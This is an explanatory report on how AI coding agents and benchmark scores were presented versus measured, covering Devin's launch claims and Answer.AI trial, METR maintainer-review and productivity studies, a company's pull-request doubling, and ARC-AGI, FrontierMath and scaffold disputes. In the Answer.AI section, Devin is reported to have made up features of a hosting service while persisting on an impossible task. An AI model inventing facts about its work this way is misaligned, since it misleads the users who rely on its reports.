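Little of this reached the public. Bloomberg's headline was *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* (2024), referring to the founders' medals in programming contests. Gergely, in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, wrote that the press described Devin as ready to do a developer's job, although by Cognition's own figure it solved about one issue in seven. He would have expected a senior engineer to solve nearly all of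 them. He suggested that Cognition used the label “AI developer” because Microsoft's GitHub Copilot already dominated the market for coding assistants, and a start-up needed a much bigger claim to get any attention.

### The freelance job

80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarizes the criticism that the Upwork video received a month later, most of it from a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. The customer wanted detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, without the request for instructions, and told it to work out the rest. Devin ran a model and wrote a report on the results.

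In the video, Devin also appears to find and fix a bug in the customer's code, but Devin had created the faulty file itself. Devin took many hours, while the critic did what the customer had asked for in about 30 minutes. Another critic, the machine-learning engineer Devansh, noticed "road damage" in the search box and inferred that Cognition had picked a job that would suit Devin. 80 Level pointed out that companies often choose favorable examples for promotional videos.

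Devin did real work in the video and recovered from errors without help. But it did not do the job the customer had advertised, so the video was not evidence for Cognition's claim that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork. The criticism of the video did not affect Devin's SWE-bench score.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Answer.AI, a research lab whose staff regularly try AI programming tools, had found few detailed accounts of people using the coding agent Devin. Its staff spent a month giving Devin their own work and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on three.

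Devin succeeded at its first task, copying data from Notion, a note-taking program, into a Google spreadsheet, and it guided the user through the menus needed to give it access. It also built a planet tracker for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The third success was a research task about building a chat bot. The staff counted it despite mistakes in the sample code because they mainly wanted to see the general approach.

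All nine of Devin's tasks that involved existing code failed or were inconclusive. In one, a staff member spent several hours trying to get Devin's version of a feature working, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. On another task, which turned out to be impossible, Devin kept trying for more than a day and made up features of the hosting service. The low success rate bothered the staff less than being unable to predict which tasks would work, because it meant they could not save Devin for the ones it was good at.

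Twenty tasks are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The tasks were also far from typical. At least three failed because Devin could not work with nbdev, a programming tool that the lab relies on and many other programmers never use. The trial was good evidence about Devin's usefulness at Answer.AI but weaker evidence about its usefulness elsewhere. The press treated it as a general verdict on Devin. Tangermann's *Blame Devin* called the agent "astonishingly bad at its job."

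The lab's success rate of 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition reported ten months earlier. This is partly luck, since the tasks were very different. Still, the job title and the video misled people more than the benchmark score did. Anyone who read the score as Gergely did, as about one success in seven, would have had roughly the right expectations of Devin.

### Devin since then

In a review of Devin's first 18 months, Cognition reported that customers merged 67% of its pull requests into their code, up from 34% a year earlier. Some of that rise could have come from customers learning which tasks to give it. Cognition said Devin was best at clearly specified work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and admitted that it did badly when requirements were vague or changed partway through.

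An outside count is similar. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public GitHub activity, reports that projects merged 70.4% of the agent's pull requests (58,822 of 83,590) between 24 August and 18 October 2026. Many of those merges are weak evidence of quality, because only 13.1% had any recorded review on GitHub, and the median time from opening to merging was 23 minutes in a sample of 120. In projects that belong to companies or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), a person had reviewed about half.

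When Devin launched, Gergely looked at Cognition's website for signs that Devin had helped build it and found none. By May 2026, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Devin was committing 89% of the code the company's engineers produced. Cognition's revenue was then running at $492 million a year. By December it was above $1.4 billion, Cognition (2026) reported, and investors valued the company at $78 billion. These are the company's own figures, and the revenue and valuation cover its other products too. Customers probably wouldn't spend that much on the agent that Answer.AI tried, but revenue doesn't measure how often Devin succeeds or how much checking its work needs.

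### What maintainers would accept

Merge rates are hard to compare because every project sets its own standard. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a more controlled test in which maintainers of well-known projects judged whether they would accept agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For the main results, maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the others as rejected.

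METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some changes were human work, but not which ones. They reviewed on GitHub as usual, with two differences. The usual automatic checks would not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, who had not been told to write any.

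The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had previously accepted all of them. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were over details on which reviewers differ.

METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. An adjusted score of 100% means maintainers accept the model's work as often as they accept work that people had already merged. Scores from the automatic tests stay the same, because all the human changes pass the tests.

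After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model. These unadjusted figures are less striking given that the same reviewers rejected 32% of the human changes.

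The adjustment adds some uncertainty. The 68% comes from 47 changes and could be off by about 13 points either way, but METR's standard error doesn't include this. If the true human rate were 55%, the 34% in METR's example would become 62%, and if it were 81%, it would become 42%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes from their projects' history, which would raise the human rate and lower the models' adjusted scores.

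The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

### Why they said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or the code was poorly written, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes did not fix the issue properly. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now passed, but with badly written code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

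Simon Ritter of the software company Azul told LeadDev that what counts as good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That is a fair point about style, though the human baseline corrects for some of this subjectivity. It does not apply to changes that left the original bug in place, which made up a meaningful share of the rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

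METR was disputing the assumption that an agent that scores 60% on a benchmark can resolve 60% of the issues in real projects. It did not claim that agents lack the ability to pass review, since better prompts and more elicitation would probably fix many of the problems. Nor was it comparing agents with people on equal terms, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. It also did not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

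The maintainers' scores also appeared to be rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but METR called this evidence weak. When it included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was about six months old when METR published. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI was improving fast enough to close even large gaps quickly.

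### One wrongly rejected fix in 27 tasks

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check, it had them review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed change on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). A month earlier, OpenAI's audit of Verified had found faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

OpenAI had examined only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and the 82 faulty ones are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Its count was also of faulty tasks, while METR's was of acceptable fixes that the tests had rejected. An agent can fail a faulty task through its own mistake, and a maintainer can reject a working fix because it is badly written.

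As a rough estimate, suppose an agent fails 200 of the 500 tasks, including all 82 faulty ones. Then about 41% of its failures are on faulty tasks, or 11 out of 27. METR's maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. If all 11 fixes worked and maintainers accepted them at that rate, they would have accepted about four or five. Some of the fixes were probably wrong, so the expected number is lower, and it is not surprising that METR found one.

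The sample was also small, and METR had not picked the changes at random. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Even at that rate, the maintainers' adjusted score for an agent that fails 40% of tasks would rise by only about 11 points, less than half of the 24-point gap. So the tests could have been unfair to agents on many tasks and still have overstated their usefulness.

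### The 2025 trial: a forecast speed-up and a measured slowdown

The maintainers judged finished code, but a change that needs more work can still save a programmer time. METR had tested this the year before in a randomized trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

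The programmers listed 246 real issues that they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each issue was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour. Because they defined each task before the assignment, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

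Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative value means that AI saves time. The result was the opposite of what everyone had predicted.

| Who estimated it | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, before the work | −24% |
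| The programmers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. The 95% interval for this 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The simple ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

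Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and the projects were large and complicated. The models missed unwritten conventions, and their output was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others.

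With 16 programmers, the trial was too small to establish how much each cause contributed. The participants also had five years' experience with the code they worked on, which most programmers don't have. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might help a great deal on new projects or unfamiliar code. They warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general, and they thought better models might soon speed up even this group.

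The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times will probably stay relevant for longer than the 19% slowdown. In its December 2026 announcement, Cognition quoted an engineer who put his gain from Devin at 10 to 15 times as "a lower bound." He may be right, since agents are far better than they were in early 2025. But the programmers in the trial were wrong by 39 percentage points about work they had just finished, so estimates like his need other evidence.

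### The follow-up that lost its comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up.

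METR thought the real effect was probably larger. By late 2025 many programmers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely to stay out of the study. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to join. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

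Suppose every task takes two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 17%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that weren't held back.

Timing had also become difficult, because programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how large the speedup was. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools are relying on a result that METR expected to go out of date, and the trial meant to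 update it could not produce a reliable replacement.

### One company doubles its output

Another approach is to follow programmers who are free to use AI as they like. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months with the help of AI. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so it was an unusually favorable place to look for gains. The data covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

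The company reached this doubling in the tenth month. The average active programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He et al. compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The study's main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, and the rest of the doubling reflects changes that affected the whole company.

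That estimate depends on the method. The simplest version of the analysis puts the average effect over all the months after adoption at about 42%. Two other methods, which compare programmers only with those who had not yet adopted AI, put it at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Because programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the data can't establish the size of the effect.

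When pay or praise depends on a count, people can raise the count without doing more, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

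Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's programmers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more cursory, as the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

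Despite this, programmers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the code was good, because METR's maintainers often rejected changes for reasons, such as poor style, that would not normally lead anyone to undo a change later. He and his colleagues also point out that they counted pull requests and did not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

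Other organizations also have people review AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations and found that people had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it.

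## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: one model name, several scores

A benchmark score comes from one version of a model, run in one way, but people usually remember it under the model's name. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with record scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The o3 released to customers four months later scored much lower on both. The December scores were real, but they came from a different version of the model that used far more computing power. A similar confusion arose in 2026 over a new version of ARC-AGI, on which one model scored 63% or 99.9%, depending on its scaffold.

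### What an ARC-AGI puzzle asks

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

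Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. A person takes about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Language models did very badly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

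### The December 2024 preview

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3 before announcing the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize does not publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to a developer's servers to test the developer's model. o3 generated six samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle for that score. With 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

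The cost is harder to establish because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize first put the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles at $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle, a figure Willison noted the same day in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). It recalculated its costs in March 2025, using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro model, and again in December 2025, using the price of o3-pro. It now gives $26 per puzzle for the 75.7% run and $4,560 for the 87.5% run, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people. For the 400 public puzzles it still lists $66,772, apparently the March figure, since 111 million tokens at the newer price of $80 per million would cost about $8,900. At the March price, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

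OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was allowed because ARC Prize had published those puzzles for training, and they did not include the 100 test puzzles. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the result a very impressive leap but warned that advance practice would have made it easier to achieve. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much the training helped.

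Chollet called the result a breakthrough, but wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on a harder set then in preparation. A combination of low-compute competition programs had already reached 81% on another private set of the original puzzles, so the benchmark was close to saturation even without o3.

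Press coverage included some of this. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* put the score from the more expensive run in its headline but also reported Chollet's forecast. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gave both scores and said they did not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. The coverage gave readers less warning that they might never be able to use the model that produced the scores.

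### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that the released version was not the model ARC Prize had tested. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave results for the released version, including its scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 set.

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | not tested |
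| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% | not tested |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |

Scores like these on 100 puzzles are uncertain by eight to ten points either way, so chance can't explain the 23-point gap between the cheaper preview run and the best run of the released model. ARC Prize listed five differences. The released o3 was a different model, it could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available than the preview. OpenAI also said it had not trained the new version directly on ARC puzzles, although the training data probably included some from the web. No experiment separated these causes, so the drop doesn't show how much of the December score came from training on ARC puzzles and how much from computing power.

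The table has no row for o3's high reasoning setting because it answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, or about 30% of all 100 if the missing answers count as wrong. The 82% isn't directly comparable to the preview's 87.5%, because the answers that came back early were more often correct and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard for that reason.

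The December measurement was accurate for the o3 preview, but it was a mistake to expect the same score from another model with the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* instead treated the new results as a correction to the old ones.

### FrontierMath: 25% and 10%

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which can take experts hours or days. Models other than OpenAI's o3 solved less than 2% of them. At the o3 launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing on each problem.

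Epoch published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model scored about 10%, give or take about 3.4 points on roughly 300 problems, so chance explains little of the gap between that score and OpenAI's higher figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The livestream and most of the later discussion were about the higher one.

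Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch as suggesting that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a stronger internal scaffold or more computing power, or because Epoch tested o3 on an updated set of questions. The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more generally useful. This made o3 better for most customers, but its scores became a less reliable guide to what OpenAI could achieve with a large budget. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, released at the same time, did better than o3 on FrontierMath.

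### Who owned the problems

Within weeks of the announcement, people noticed another problem with the 25% score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that the public learned of this only when the company announced its record. Fortune (2025) called the episode "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

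Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalizing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Epoch had asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November and received it shortly before the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known which company was paying.

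None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. A company needs the problems to run the test itself, and a model that had memorized the solutions would probably have scored higher than the released o3's 10%. That score is weak evidence about the December model, however, because the released o3 was a different model. Testing on the 50 reserved problems could reveal widespread memorization but not a small advantage, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

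Epoch admitted that it should have told contributors more, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start. Outside money is common in this field. ARC Prize, for example, accepts donations from AI labs, though it says the donations have no influence on its testing. The FrontierMath arrangement went further, because the company reporting the record also owned the test and had most of the solutions.

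By September 2026, the argument over 10% or 25% had little bearing on what the best models could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, a later and harder set of FrontierMath problems.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same colored grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules or require the test taker to work out what a symbol stands for. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle. ARC Prize had more than 400 people with no special training try the puzzles to confirm that all of them were solvable. It released the set in March 2025, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper published that May, reported a score of 3% for o3.

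Reasoning models soon exceeded that figure, so it was not their limit. In November 2026 ARC Prize measured 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores rose almost as much in ARC Prize's own competition, which tests purpose-built programs on puzzles that no AI company has seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% a year later.

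Some of the progress on the grid puzzles may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence that models have trained on similar puzzles, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colors, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the colors. The model's training had clearly covered the format, but the run doesn't show that it included the private puzzles or how much it raised the model's score.

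### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with simple video games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid, and on each turn it can press one of a few keys or select a cell. It has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, then use what it learned on later, harder levels. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition.

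The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needed h actions to finish a level and the agent needed a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the official test stops the run. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

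At release the best model score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. These percentages measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester would have scored about 48% under the formula used for the models. The models were still far behind that spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

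### Scores with other scaffolds

Those tests used a deliberately plain scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a harness) with a short prompt and no tools. Within a day, developers reported 36% with their own scaffold, which did not qualify for the official leaderboard. A commenter on lairv's post *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* called the restriction arbitrary, arguing that any model that uses tools needs some scaffold.

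In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complained in more detail that the official scaffold threw away a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

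In August NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a scaffold it had first used to speed up software for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervisor program steps in when the agent stops making progress. NVIDIA reported that AVO raised Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%, and that the agent completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games and they are easier than the private ones. To illustrate the problem, it published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. NVIDIA did nothing like that with AVO, which was not originally designed for games, but a perfect public score can't show how well the system would handle games its developers had never seen. Strands Agents, which offers a toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95%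 with a design that keeps the history in a log file and looks up only the relevant parts.

ARC Prize then began testing models in two ways. By its definitions, the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also uses the developer's features for managing memory. ARC Prize published results for both on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows them beside the earlier and later scores.

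| Model | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
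| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

The comparison that spread, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two scaffolds. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed this out three days after the launch and acknowledged that her publication, The Next Web, had printed the comparison. But her headline overstates the harness's contribution. Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard scaffold, a larger gain than the 37 points Astra got from the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings on easier games.

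Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit must come from how it handles the rest of the history. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less than the best standard run ($18,817 versus $26,098), because an agent that retains what it has learned needs less text to finish a game.

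Even the adapter score changed around the launch. Fortune found that it was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to reporters and 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. It may have switched to the best result, since ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% two settings lower.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which it did with the adapter. Mowshowitz also quotes ARC Prize's standard score for the model, 70.3%. The adapter version of the test is now saturated, but the standard version can still distinguish between models.

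### Should the scaffold count?

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to know how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. If a scaffold contains hints about the games, the model's score partly reflects the skill of the scaffold's engineers. The foundation tested this by hiring researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then running the scaffolds on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it, which showed that the model could read the grids and send valid moves. The improvement did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

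OpenAI argues that a test should use a model as customers do. Codex keeps a model's reasoning between actions, so a score from a setup that discards it predicts little about performance in Codex. A plain scaffold also favors a model that writes its thinking into its replies over one that OpenAI has trained to think privately and rely on having those thoughts later. Better scaffolds have shown that earlier scores were too low on other benchmarks too, including CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research.

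Much of the disagreement goes away once general memory settings are separated from advice about particular games. The provider adapter worked on semi-private games, so it passes the test that the foundation's hired researchers failed. AVO may be just as general, but its published result covers only public games. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from outside scaffolds would end up inside companies' products, and by reporting two scores it has accepted part of OpenAI's case. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a product. The standard score is safer for comparing models from different companies because each company's adapter is different, but it may underrate a model that depends on its private reasoning.

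### What a score has to state

The same problem affects ordinary launch announcements. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared four from a single week in September 2026 and found that their tables combined results from companies' own tests with scores copied from leaderboards and rivals. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie accepts reusing published scores if the setup is the same, but objects to tables that put a carefully tuned new model next to older or less favorable results for its competitors.

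Two scores are comparable only if readers can check that these details match, or know how they differ:

- The exact version of the model, and whether it is the one customers can use.
- The version of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and whether they were public or private.
- The scaffold, including its tools, what the model remembers between steps, and whether the builders had seen the tasks.
- The reasoning setting, the number of attempts, any limit on steps or time, and the cost, with the price used to calculate it.
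- The scoring rule, including what happens to unanswered tasks. The released o3 at high reasoning got 82% of its answers right but solved only about 30% of the puzzles.
- Any training on the benchmark's own tasks or on close imitations.
- Who ran the test, who paid for the benchmark, and who had the answers beforehand.

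## METR's time horizons: a trend measured with too few hard tasks

The same score on two benchmarks can reflect very different abilities if one test is much harder. To avoid this problem, METR, the organization that timed programmers with and without AI, proposed a new measure in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months, and forecasters extended the trend to predict when AI would do days or months of work. By February 2026 the best model could solve most of METR's hardest tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours and corrected this to 12 hours eleven days later, but the data were compatible with anything from 5 to 66 hours.

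### What the number means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, on which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Most of the human times come from contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task, METR uses an estimate.

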